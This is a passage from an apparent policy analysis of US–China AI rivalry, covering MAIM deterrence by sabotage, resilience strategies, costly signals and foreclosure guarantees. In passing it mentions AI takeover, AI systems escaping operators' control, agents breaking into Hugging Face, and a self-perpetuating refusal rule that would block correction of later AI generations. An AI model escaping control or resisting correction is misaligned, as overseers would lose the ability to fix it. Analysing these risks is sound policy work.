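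The second mistake could be common even with good intelligence, because dangerous projects are rare. Suppose an intelligence agency watches 100 large AI projects, two of which are attempting a recursion. It recognises a real attempt 90% of the time and wrongly suspects a harmless project 10% of the time. On average it raises 1.8 correct alarms and 9.8 false ones, so about five alarms in six are wrong. If the agency cuts its rate of false suspicion to 1%, about a third of its alarms are still wrong.

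Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frightened states in any race to superintelligence would misread each other, with or without MAIM, and that agreed red lines and inspections would at least reduce the confusion. They are right that the race causes the problem. But without a doctrine of sabotage, a false alarm might lead to more spending or a diplomatic protest, whereas a government that had publicly promised to respond with sabotage would be under pressure to follow through.

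Inspections would be the best remedy, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writing in a personal capacity, argues that this reasoning is circular. A state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, but to get them it must threaten to punish violations it can't yet detect. It could instead threaten harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, but that would look like blackmail, and the rival would have strong reason to resist.

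Arnold's objection still holds. The circle can be broken, since superpowers have sometimes accepted scrutiny after a bad scare, as they did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but a plan that needs such a scare to get started is dangerous.

### Does a vague red line still deter?

Nobody can say exactly when a rival's AI becomes intolerable. Wildeford and Delaney therefore expect *salami slicing*, in which a state advances in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war. The MIRI essay adds that AI tends to improve in many areas at once. A laboratory trying to build a better programming assistant will probably also build a better AI researcher. Developers can't reliably predict a new model's abilities, which may improve considerably after its main training ends.

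Hendrycks and Khoja offer a recursion as one fairly definite line, but they deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Law also uses loose terms such as "reasonable", and Hendrycks and Khoja think tax law is fragile because it mostly avoids them.

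The comparison with a cyberattack on the power grid is of limited help. A blackout is a single event that everyone would notice. It is also unclear whether deterrence has prevented one, since few states would gain much by causing a blackout in peacetime. The IAPS review gives a better example, Russian flights near NATO airspace. NATO has never said exactly what would make it shoot down an intruding aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never do so.

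A vague threat of this kind could discourage a sudden, conspicuous leap. It is much weaker against gradual progress, which is how the automation of research has advanced so far. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. It is unclear whether a worried rival should have acted when that share was 10% or should wait until it reaches 60%. Setting the threshold at full automation would remove this ambiguity, but may leave little time to respond.

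MIRI's essay recommends drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which satellites and trade records can reveal before anyone starts a recursion. But states would then have to give up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind, and would find it harder to justify attacking a half-built data centre than a project visibly out of control. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines might become necessary, which narrows their disagreement with MIRI.

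### Would sabotage do more than cause delay?

Engineers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy and replace broken machines. The MIRI essay notes that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the AI race exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but he hadn't yet seen it halt development.

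Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a government loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it has an incentive to take the chance and defy it.

A simple calculation shows how effective sabotage would have to be. Let *s* be the chance that it stops the project, *G* the gain from a project that escapes, and *K* the loss when sabotage succeeds. If giving up the project brings no benefit, racing pays when

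(1 − *s*) × *G* > *s* × *K*

If *G* is nine times *K*, sabotage must succeed more than 90% of the time to deter, and if *G* is 99 times *K*, more than 99% of the time. A larger prize therefore requires more reliable sabotage, and the case for MAIM starts from the assumption that the prize is enormous.

A state whose sabotage isn't good enough to deter a rival can threaten further harm. With *G* at 9, *K* at 1 and a 50% chance that sabotage succeeds, the target is deterred only if it expects to lose more than 9 from successful sabotage. At least 8 of that must come from punishment beyond the project itself. Deterrence by denial could then turn into deterrence by punishment, which worries Abecassis because threats of punishment tend to be less stable.

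Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it stops nobody. Threats against the riskiest methods could push a rival towards safer ones, and the cost of guarding against sabotage would leave less money for research. A state that went on anyway, refusing inspections and fortifying its laboratories, would reveal its intentions. These benefits are real, but slowing a determined rival and learning more about it is less than the name "mutual assured" implies.

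Their case improves if a state gets something in return for giving up its project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) emphasises that mutual deterrence slows both sides. Suppose each state holds back when the other does, and each values this mutual restraint at 4 on the same scale. With *G* at 9 and *K* at 1, racing now pays only if 9 − 10*s* is greater than 4. Sabotage then deters racing if it succeeds more than 50% of the time, rather than more than 90%. The objection that sabotage only delays a project, though strong against a bare threat, is therefore much weaker when the threat enforces a bargain both sides want.

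### Hiding and hardening the computers

A state that fears sabotage can spread its computing over many sites, put it underground or protect it better against hackers. Wildeford and Delaney think it could also conceal its progress, so that rivals would not know where to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja consider such measures impractical for now. Data centres are so large and give off so much heat that burying them would be difficult, and the time and money spent on protection would slow the project. The data centres' supply chains are also fragile.

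The argument is reasonable for the next few years, but it may weaken later. The same reader of the IAPS review calculates that if AI training becomes three times as efficient every year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years. A government could easily hide a project of that size. MAIM would then have to rely on states agreeing to keep their computing visible and concentrated, or on threats against anyone who starts building underground.

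Hardening laboratories against only some kinds of attack might be worse than not hardening them at all. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if laboratories became very good at stopping hackers and saboteurs but stayed exposed to missiles, the result would be dangerously unstable, because a frightened state could choose only between doing nothing and bombing them.

The opposite policy is also risky. A laboratory that leaves itself open to Chinese hackers for the sake of stability is open to other hackers too, who may want to steal the model. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to keep powerful AI away from terrorists. The comment in MAIM's defence treats theft by a rival state as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states. That may be true between Washington and Beijing, but a copied model could spread to people whom nobody can deter. It is hard to see how a laboratory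 could be secure against criminals but vulnerable to the best hackers in the world.

### Could an attack stay limited?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr don't find the threat believable. As Mazarr summarises their argument, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and intelligence on AI will rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. They warn that the outcome could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

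Smaller attacks also carry some risk of nuclear escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be more dangerous. According to the IAPS review, the United States probably could not tell that a long-range Chinese missile was carrying a conventional warhead. A Chinese strike meant to destroy one building might therefore start a nuclear war.

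Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics confuse self-defence with aggression. They argue that the aggressor is the state that tries to dominate everyone else, and that opinion will come to accept sabotage as the danger becomes clear, much as it came to accept mutual assured destruction, which nobody would have taken seriously in 1930. But a justified attack can still be dangerous, because the target's reaction will depend on whether it sees itself as the innocent party. It probably will, particularly if the data centre also runs its hospitals and banks.

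The IAPS discussion contains a stronger reply. Because the escalation ladder has so many small steps, a government under cyberattack could respond in kind, and leaders who want to look tough would have an alternative to war. The United States and China already tolerate a good deal of hacking. This makes long, low-level sabotage more likely than a sudden exchange of missiles, at least in peacetime.

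A crisis over Taiwan would change that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to end in war, and Delaney notes that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. The escalation objection is therefore only moderately strong against the lower rungs of the ladder but decisive against the upper ones, which a state is most likely to need when the lower ones have failed.

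### Does a stable equilibrium exist?

Some critics claim that MAIM can't be stable even in theory because it isn't a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. One version of the claim treats the prize for reaching superintelligence as infinite, so that no threat can outweigh it. That assumption is too strong, because a government that valued the prize infinitely would accept certain nuclear war for a tiny chance of winning it, and MAD wouldn't restrain it either.

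A better version is about what each state can see. Suppose the leading state can hold back or race, and its rival can wait or sabotage. Each cell of the table lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Rival waits | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Leader races | 8, −10 | −4, −2 |

If the rival has to choose without knowing what the leader is doing, no pair of definite choices is stable. A leader that holds back gives its rival no reason to attack. But if the rival waits, the leader gains by racing, which gives the rival a reason to sabotage, which in turn gives the leader a reason to hold back. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, with the leader racing 20% of the time and the rival sabotaging 80% of the time, so four attacks in five hit a leader that was holding back. On average the leader loses 1.6 and the rival loses 2. This outcome is close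 to the mutual sabotage in Root's one-shot game.

If the rival can see what the leader is doing in time to stop it, and sabotage works, the rival will sabotage only if the leader races. The leader knows this and holds back, and both get a payoff of 0. Neither would gain by changing its strategy alone, so MAIM has a stable equilibrium under these conditions.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. It gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's hope that deterrence will lead to inspections, because both states do better when the rival can see what the other is doing. It also shows why Arnold's objection is the most serious, since vague red lines and weak sabotage only weaken deterrence, whereas poor visibility leads a state to attack rivals that have done what it wanted.

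*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) reaches a similar position without a formal model. It treats threatened sabotage as a possible default but describes its stability as very uncertain. It suggests combining better monitoring with limits on AI infrastructure, which would lengthen the *breakout time*, the time a state would need to get from permitted activity to a dangerous capability. States would then be using the threat of sabotage to enforce an arms control agreement.

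### What 2026 changed

The largest data centres have become easier targets to find. Cottier and Bye's estimates imply that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the computing power of more than a million H100 chips in one place. Satellite images can reveal the size of such a site, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to run AI that develops new AI systems.

Computing power is also divided so unevenly that the deterrence may not be mutual. If each side destroyed some of the other's computing power, equal to 5% of the world total, the United States would lose about 7% of what it has and China would lose half, because their shares of the total are 72% and 10%. China's losses would also be harder to replace, since Huawei makes so few chips. Beijing therefore has less to gain than Washington from a war of attrition against data centres, even though it may have more reason to fear a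 breakthrough by its rival.

AI has become much better at hacking. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety policy. This should make the lower rungs of the ladder easier to carry out, although the same skills can help defenders find and repair their weaknesses first. It may also make the signals that MAIM depends on harder to interpret. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to a company, and no government had ordered the attack, but a Chinese laboratory that suffered a similar break-in might reasonably suspect Washington.

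Cutting a data centre's power may achieve less than people expect. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American authorities could quickly cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, and concludes that they could not legally do so. A foreign saboteur could ignore the law but would still face some of the practical obstacles. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power, and even the home government might struggle to find the machines running a particular system.

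The biggest change is to the time a rival has to respond. Abecassis argued that a recursion could be over before anyone responded, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections give it months or years. Suppose a recursion would take 12 months at the old pace of research, and a rival needs eight months to detect it, confirm it and act. The rival then has four months to spare. If research moves twice as fast, as METR estimated for well-defined tasks at Anthropic, the recursion takes six months and the rival is too late. At 1.4 times the old pace, METR's alternative estimate, the rival has about two weeks to spare. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a fairly modest acceleration could remove the warning MAIM relies on. Having less time also gives a nervous government a reason to act earlier, on weaker evidence.

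The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's organisation, has urged policymakers to implement the whole MAIM strategy. The United States still had no national AI deterrence strategy in July 2026, when *AI Security Priorities* (2026) called for one. It proposed that Washington commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state stole American models or attacked AI infrastructure. It also proposed a detailed, mostly secret plan to guide officials and a shorter, vaguer public statement to influence adversaries.

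Such a strategy would deter the attacks that other states must be able to threaten for MAIM to work. If the strategy succeeded, China would find it harder to hold back an American bid for superintelligence, which Americans who want to stay ahead may consider an advantage. Frelinger and Mueller also want to make American AI harder to attack, though their aim is to reduce the risk of conflict.

Armed forces may start to treat data centres as targets whatever their governments think of MAIM. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) expects this to happen as AI becomes part of military operations, and compares data centres to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It adds that many communities already resent new data centres and the power and water projects that supply them, and that a foreign government could quietly encourage their opposition. Such a campaign might delay an AI programme as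 long as a cyberattack would, and the target might never be able to tell it from ordinary local politics.

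## Resilience and credible promises as alternatives to threats

To feel safer, a government can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI, make its own AI programme better able to survive an attack, or try to convince the rival that no attack is necessary. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on an AI programme. A state can protect the programme so that an attack would probably fail, threaten enough retaliation to make an attack not worthwhile, or reassure and reward the rival so that it prefers to leave things as they are.

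### Protect, retaliate or reassure

Protection has to cover laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves, and people, from researchers to investors, because an attacker could target any of them. A thick roof helps against missiles but not hackers, and neither a roof nor better software stops someone from bribing an engineer. The state must pay for most of these defences in advance, and the attacker can then choose whatever remains exposed. Mueller also counts strikes on the rival's means of attack as protection, but such strikes between the United States and China could start a major war.

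Retaliation can look cheaper, because the United States already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. But damaging the attacker's AI in return may not be enough. In Mueller's chess comparison, a state that is losing the race might gladly give up a rook to take its opponent's queen. The victim would then have to threaten something more valuable than the attacker's AI, and the attacker may doubt that the victim would carry out that threat. Putting data centres near cities could make the threat more believable, because an attack would be more likely to cause escalation, but Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting them away from cities.

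Reassurance could include joint AI development by American and Chinese companies, openness about research, and even leaving one's own data centres exposed. In AI 2040's *Plan A*, an especially far-reaching scenario from the AI Futures Project, humanity makes all AI research public, delays superintelligence until 2040 and deliberately accepts "mutually assured compute destruction".

Mueller doubts that reassurance will do much between Washington and Beijing in the near term, because reputations change slowly and suspicious governments notice whatever confirms their suspicions. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. For example, access to American chips that is renewed each year would give China something to lose, while a single large shipment would not.

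The three approaches partly conflict. A state cannot fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival, and sharing technology may calm the rival but also strengthen it. Backup power, spare capacity and better ways to trace cyberattacks avoid this problem because they protect a country without giving it much new power to attack. Mueller finds such measures especially attractive for that reason.

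### Why covert sabotage is hard to punish

A threat of retaliation deters only attackers who expect their victim to identify them. Suppose a government would gain 10 from an attack that delays a rival's AI. If the rival is certain to find out who did it, a punishment slightly worse than 10 is enough to deter the attack. If the chance is only 20%, the punishment must be worse than 50, because 20% of 50 is 10.

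A threat to do five times as much damage is harder to believe. The victim may also be unsure whom to blame. If a president who is 60% sure that China ruined a training run retaliates, there is a 40% chance of punishing China for something it didn't do. The real cause might have been an engineer's mistake.

Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. A saboteur could try to compensate by attacking repeatedly. Twelve attacks that each delayed a project by two weeks would set it back nearly six months. But if each had an independent 20% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure would be about 93%. Retaliation is therefore a weak deterrent against a single act of sabotage but a better one against a long campaign, provided the victim keeps investigating.

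Better attribution may be more useful than harsher threats. If investigators raised their chance of identifying the attacker from 20% to 50%, the punishment needed to deter a single attack would fall by 60%. They would also be less likely to blame the wrong country.

### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies mainly on protection. A state that can absorb a rival's breakthrough and recover has less reason to panic or strike first. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race to AGI turns out, and to leave the country's leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

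Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to build an AI industry that can keep working after an attack, and the ability to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. If China used AI to design drones that American radar couldn't detect, for example, the United States would need to develop a new sensor quickly, and would need enough surviving AI to help with the work.

According to the *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, the strategy includes hardened and dispersed infrastructure, spare capacity and protection for key staff. It also proposes a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would watch for dangerous military uses of AI in other countries.

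The review also lists five assumptions a country must make if it relies on sprinting to AGI: it will get there first, the benefits will come quickly, rivals won't attack in the meantime, the advantage will last, and society will cope with the disruption. Even if each is 80% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33% if they are independent.

Rideout also rests on an assumption about how long a lead lasts. According to the review, the benefits of AGI may spread gradually, organisations may be slow to use it, and followers may catch up quickly. In the main example of the earlier model of preventive attack, the declining state attacked if the drop in its chance of winning, multiplied by the number of future periods the drop would last, was more than 0.7. A drop of 0.3 must therefore last at least three periods to justify an attack. If resilience halves the drop to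 0.15, it must last at least five. A follower that can limit the damage and expects to catch up soon therefore has good reason to wait.

A short lead may reassure the leader less. If the leader knows its advantage will disappear in two years, it may be tempted to use that advantage while it can, as Burdette and Demelash fear. Rideout therefore works best when the lead is short and the follower's defences make it fairly useless for attack.

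The strategy fails if the lead keeps growing. AI that speeds up its own development could let the leader pull further ahead each month while the follower rebuilt its defences against outdated weapons. Riding out the transition might then, in the review's words, "merely postpone strategic irrelevance". METR's estimate of faster research at Anthropic makes a growing lead more plausible than it was when Frelinger and Mueller wrote, though weapons still take time to build and test. Even if nuclear weapons kept the follower safe from conquest, backup power would not restore its economic position.

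The review also finds a contradiction between the claim by critics of MAIM that spies can't reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI and Rideout's reliance on an intelligence centre to notice dangerous new uses of AI in time. The contradiction is only partial, because a new missile or drone needs test flights and factories, which are easier to see than the importance of a training run. But a new cyberweapon may appear without warning, so Rideout needs defences that work against attacks nobody has predicted.

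Another objection in the review is that the strategy may not be as cheap as its designers say, because spare data centres and stricter security would take money and engineers away from research. A further objection is that Beijing might see hardened American laboratories as preparation for a bid for dominance. That risk depends on what the United States protects, since a training cluster under a mountain might seem threatening in a way that a city water supply able to run without computers would not.

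American resilience seems to be falling behind. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of the country's critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. This gives foreign attackers more targets. Mueller expects the private companies that own much of the AI industry to resist costly precautions unless they see the need.

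RAND researchers have continued to argue for preparing without betting on one outcome. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, presents resilience and risk management as core parts of competing in AI. A longer RAND paper, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy. Under this strategy, Washington would develop options now that it might need later, including emergency plans, better knowledge of the most advanced systems at home and abroad, and tools for checking compliance with any future agreement.

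### Mazarr's resilient equilibrium

Mazarr combines resilience with promises. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium" and gives it four elements:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and they avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest they want to subjugate others.
- Each gathers better intelligence on AI progress, misuse and loss of control, and on who is behind any attack.
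- The United States keeps investing so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- Society as a whole becomes harder to disrupt, through much stronger cybersecurity, dispersed AI infrastructure, disaster recovery and practice at running services when their normal systems fail.

He considers the last element the most important. He wants an equivalent of nuclear second-strike capability, so that enough of a country's AI, economy and armed forces would survive any attack for it to retaliate in several ways.

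Mazarr bases this on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so neither country will ever gain an absolute advantage overnight. He expects that discoveries will still need laboratory tests and new products will need factories. He thinks the greater danger is a series of separate emergencies, such as an engineered pathogen, an attack on infrastructure or an AI system that escapes control. In February 2026 he wrote that the first might come within months. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the kind of event he had in mind, though much less serious than a pathogen.

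The forecast has held up fairly well so far, since AI is still improving from one model to the next rather than in one leap. But if the steps come every few weeks, a government may have no more time to adapt than it would after a sudden breakthrough.

If his programme keeps both countries roughly level, neither has much reason to fear domination. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, level competitors take the fewest precautions. Staying even may therefore reduce the danger of an attack but increase the danger of an accident, unless the two governments also agree on safety standards.

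The promise not to attack is useful mainly as a starting point. A government could secretly break it through the sabotage that is hardest to trace, so the rival's trust would depend on its ability to detect violations. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

### Why a leader's promise is hard to believe

A promise not to attack a rival's laboratories doesn't cover what a state would do with its own superintelligence. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, or "trample" them, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Under this kind of restraint, the United States would not use its lead to end its rivals' existence as sovereign states, but it could still develop AI as fast as it liked and outcompete them economically.

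The promise has to come mainly from the government, even though private companies build the most powerful models. Patell and Guest point out that the government could buy these systems or form closer ties with the companies, and that foreign governments may assume such ties exist even if they don't. For instance, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers saw it as evidence of American state power.

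Patell and Guest describe two obstacles to a believable promise:

- The *power shift problem* is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may mean little to it after AI has made it far richer and stronger.
- The *type shift problem* is that the people in power, or their aims, may change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may have a successor who doesn't want it, or may find that dominance looks more attractive once it is within reach.

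### Four costly signals

Words alone are weak evidence of a government's intentions, because an aggressive government can say them as easily as a peaceful one. A *costly signal* is an action that conveys intentions credibly because a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Quek's classification of these signals into four types, which differ in when the state bears the loss and in whether keeping its promise spares it that loss.

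| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise save it the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise that puts its reputation at risk |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | The immediate expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later, often repeatedly | No | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers some or all of the cost | Assets that another country holds and later returns |

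Sunk and installment costs are poor signals of restraint here. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 30 units. A restrained United States would pay up to 30 to reassure its rival and avoid the war. An aggressive one that expected to gain 100 by exploiting its lead would pay up to 130, because peace would spare it the war and give it time to exploit that lead. It could therefore copy any signal that a restrained government would send. This reverses the usual logic of costly signals, in which the state with bad intentions is willing to pay less.

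Tying hands and reducible costs are more likely to work because they make breaking a promise less attractive. If exploiting a lead is worth 100 to an aggressive state and the penalty for breaking its word is 20, the state still gains 80 by breaking it, so the promise won't reassure anyone who is sure the state is aggressive. In Patell and Guest's model, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain. A penalty of 100 or more would work without revealing anything about the state's intentions, because even an aggressive government would have no reason to break its word.

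A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if the United States benefits. Foreign governments can normally punish a state by refusing to trust it next time, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer need their trust. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because the country would have to rule as a hated tyrant when it could have become rich and admired peacefully, but they doubt this would be enough on its own.

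### When a modest signal is enough

The problem becomes easier if the rival is unsure that it will face an aggressive superpower. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were trampled and 10 if it fought a preventive war. It is then better off waiting if it thinks the chance of being trampled is below 10/100, or 10%.

Suppose the rival puts the chance at 12%, slightly above that threshold for attack. Of this, 4 percentage points come from possible American governments that would gain only 15 from exploiting their lead, and the other 8 come from governments that would gain 100. A penalty of 20 would stop the first group but not the second. The rival's estimate would then fall to 8%, and waiting would become the better choice. The penalty could therefore prevent a war in this milder case, even though it reassures nobody in the hardest one.

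Which case is more realistic depends on what leaders in Beijing believe. Patell and Guest note that a rival may also expect to catch up later, in which case the promise would have to last only until then. If AI leads prove as temporary as Rideout assumes, promises will also be easier to keep.

Changing intentions can still undo the reassurance. If each presidential election brings a 5% chance of a government that would exploit its lead, the chance that at least one has come to power is just under 10% after two elections and about 14% after three. A rival willing to accept a 10% risk could trust the promise through two elections but not a third. The promise is easier to trust if AGI arrives soon, because fewer elections would come first. But the calculation assumes that a given government doesn't become more aggressive as it nears dominance, and Patell and Guest warn that a rival may expect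 it to.

### Rules for models, weapons and presidents

Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures, since each would probably be too weak on its own. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how their AI systems should behave. A model that followed this rule would refuse to help plan the destruction of another state. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty, both in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China.

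The United States could evade the rule fairly easily, because a developer could rewrite the specification or train a second model without it. The model also might not always follow the specification. Patell and Guest would therefore add rules for the government's use of AI. Officials would have to record and audit any removal of the guarantee, limit access to models that lacked it, and follow a public procedure to change the specification. These rules wouldn't stop a determined president, but breaking the promise would involve more people, so it would be more likely that one of them objected or leaked it.

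They also suggest changes to how Washington controls secret weapons and the use of force:

- The Pentagon could stop using its most restrictive secrecy status for AI-derived weapons. Under that status, only a few members and staff on the relevant congressional committees learn about a programme.
- The government could declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against another state.
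- Congress could set a fixed deadline for telling it about covert operations. At present, the president can limit some reports to eight congressional leaders, and the law requires late notice only "in a timely fashion".

The wording of such laws would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might take a few hours and involve no soldiers, so the bill would not have covered it.

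Appointing officials with a record of favouring restraint could also help, as could regular talks between the two governments. Talks commit neither side to much, but they would give Washington a chance to find out whether Beijing believes American promises before it is too late. Repeated contact also gives a rival new evidence about intentions, which may change. Some other measures could backfire. A new rule for AI superweapons, for example, might convince Beijing that the United States expects to have them soon, and so cause the panic it was meant to prevent.

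### Could the leader remove the option?

A *foreclosure guarantee* would go further than any penalty by making it impossible or nearly impossible for the United States to trample others. It might ensure that American AI lacks certain capabilities, such as the ability to design wonder weapons, or that it would refuse to use those capabilities even if the president asked. A rival that was sure of such a guarantee could rely on it no matter who won the next election.

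But Patell and Guest identify several reasons why no country could give one today. Developers can't yet make AI systems reliably refuse dangerous requests, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply train many of its refusals away. A rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret systems, which might require tracking large numbers of chips across the country. Even a harmless-looking research model could invent something with military uses. An AI that kept its promise might also help build a successor that didn't.

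In theory, each generation of AI could refuse to build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. This could be dangerous because engineers need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a rule that no later generation could remove would also make mistakes permanent.

Patell and Guest also discuss three more speculative mechanisms, which they admit are far outside what any government would accept now.

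*Escrow* is a reducible cost. The United States would hand something valuable to a third party, which would return it if the promise held and keep or destroy it otherwise. Chips are a good candidate because American companies could keep using them remotely while another country housed them. It is hard to choose an amount that will still matter as the economy grows. Assets worth 5% of the American economy today would be worth only 0.5% of it if AI made the economy ten times larger. The United States might also be able to seize the assets by force, though it would have to act against the third party and the country it was betraying at the same time.

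*Active shields* are weapons that work only in defence. For example, a missile might stay locked until its sensors detected an enemy attack. Most of the American arsenal would need such a lock, or the United States could attack with the rest, and the rival would need proof that nobody could remove the locks. Both sides would also want to fool the sensors. The United States could do so to unlock its weapons for a first strike, and the rival could do so to keep them locked during its own attack. A lock that disabled a missile whenever it entered the rival's airspace would be easier to build, but it would also make the missile useless for retaliation.

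*Automatic degradation* would punish a first strike by disabling some of the attacker's own assets, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a milder version. If a party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A physical mechanism would be much riskier, because a rival that faked the evidence of a first strike could turn off its enemy's defences.

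The follower's own resilience may do more than any of these devices, because it reduces what the leader could gain by breaking its word. If China's nuclear forces and hardened infrastructure cut the value of exploiting an American lead from 100 to 15, the penalty of 20, previously too small, would be enough to deter the United States from doing so. A leader that wants others to believe its promise therefore has a reason to tolerate, and perhaps welcome, defences that make its rival harder to dominate.

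### Is reassurance a concession?

Patell and Guest argue that the purpose of such promises is to protect the United States, though many Americans would object to limiting their country to make a rival feel better. A preventive war with a country as strong as China would be extremely damaging even if America won, and a promise that makes such a war less likely may be worth more than the ability to destroy the other state. They cite the Cold War, when Washington at times designed its nuclear forces for stability even when other designs might have been better for winning a nuclear war.

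This answer is convincing for promises that restrict only aggression, because a government with no aggressive plans loses little by requiring itself to consult Congress first. It is less convincing for mechanisms that could fail during a real attack. An American president could reasonably refuse to rely on a missile that might stay locked when the country needed it, even if the lock reassured China.

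One promise may also lead to demands for others. Patell and Guest worry that if the United States becomes able to bind itself, rivals may try to coerce it into commitments that go well beyond respecting sovereignty. Beijing might ask for a promise to stop arming Taiwan, for example. Asking China to accept similar limits would make the bargain fairer, and some mechanisms might work better if both countries adopted them. But most of the measures for Congress and the Pentagon have no obvious Chinese equivalent, because the Communist Party does not answer to an independent legislature.

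The narrow promise also doesn't address a declining state's fear of the peace terms it will have to accept later. To ease that fear, the United States would have to promise to share some of its gains or to limit how hard it would bargain. That would be a real concession, and the United States could reasonably ask for something in return.

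## Agreeing to slow down and checking compliance

Washington and Beijing could each ask the other to develop advanced AI more slowly. In this section, restraint means this slowdown, usually through a shared limit on the largest *training runs*, the long computations that produce new models. The two governments would agree to a limit only if both thought racing was a mistake and each could check what the other was doing.

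### Is a race self-defeating?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue from the racers' own assumptions that a state has reason to race to superintelligence only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and the state's rivals know this. But if both are true, the rivals also have reason to attack the project before it succeeds.

They see three ways to avoid such an attack, none of them attractive. The rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then they wouldn't be racing. The leader might hide its project, but the size of the data centres would make that difficult. Or the rivals might hold back because they expected to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Tight security would stop spies from stealing the research and erasing the lead, but it would also make an attack more tempting.

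An advantage in AI is decisive only if the technology improves too fast for anyone to catch up, and that speed leaves little time to learn how to control it. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it.

Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled such a system could overpower their own country's courts, legislature and army. An American victory might therefore destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. Citizens have good reason to fear this, but it may not deter a president who expects to control the system.

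*Against racing to AGI* lists five possible catastrophes: AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. These depend on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others. If each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%.

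*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which shares two authors with that paper, adds the simpler danger that a country may race and lose. It also warns that if the United States races, it could create the competitor Americans fear, since China shows little public sign of trying to reach superintelligence first.

These arguments work best against people who expect superintelligence to bring total dominance. They are weaker against an official who wants a moderate, lasting lead in AI, because a moderate lead gives China less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. The difficulty is that both efforts would rely on the same companies and data centres.

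### The case for racing

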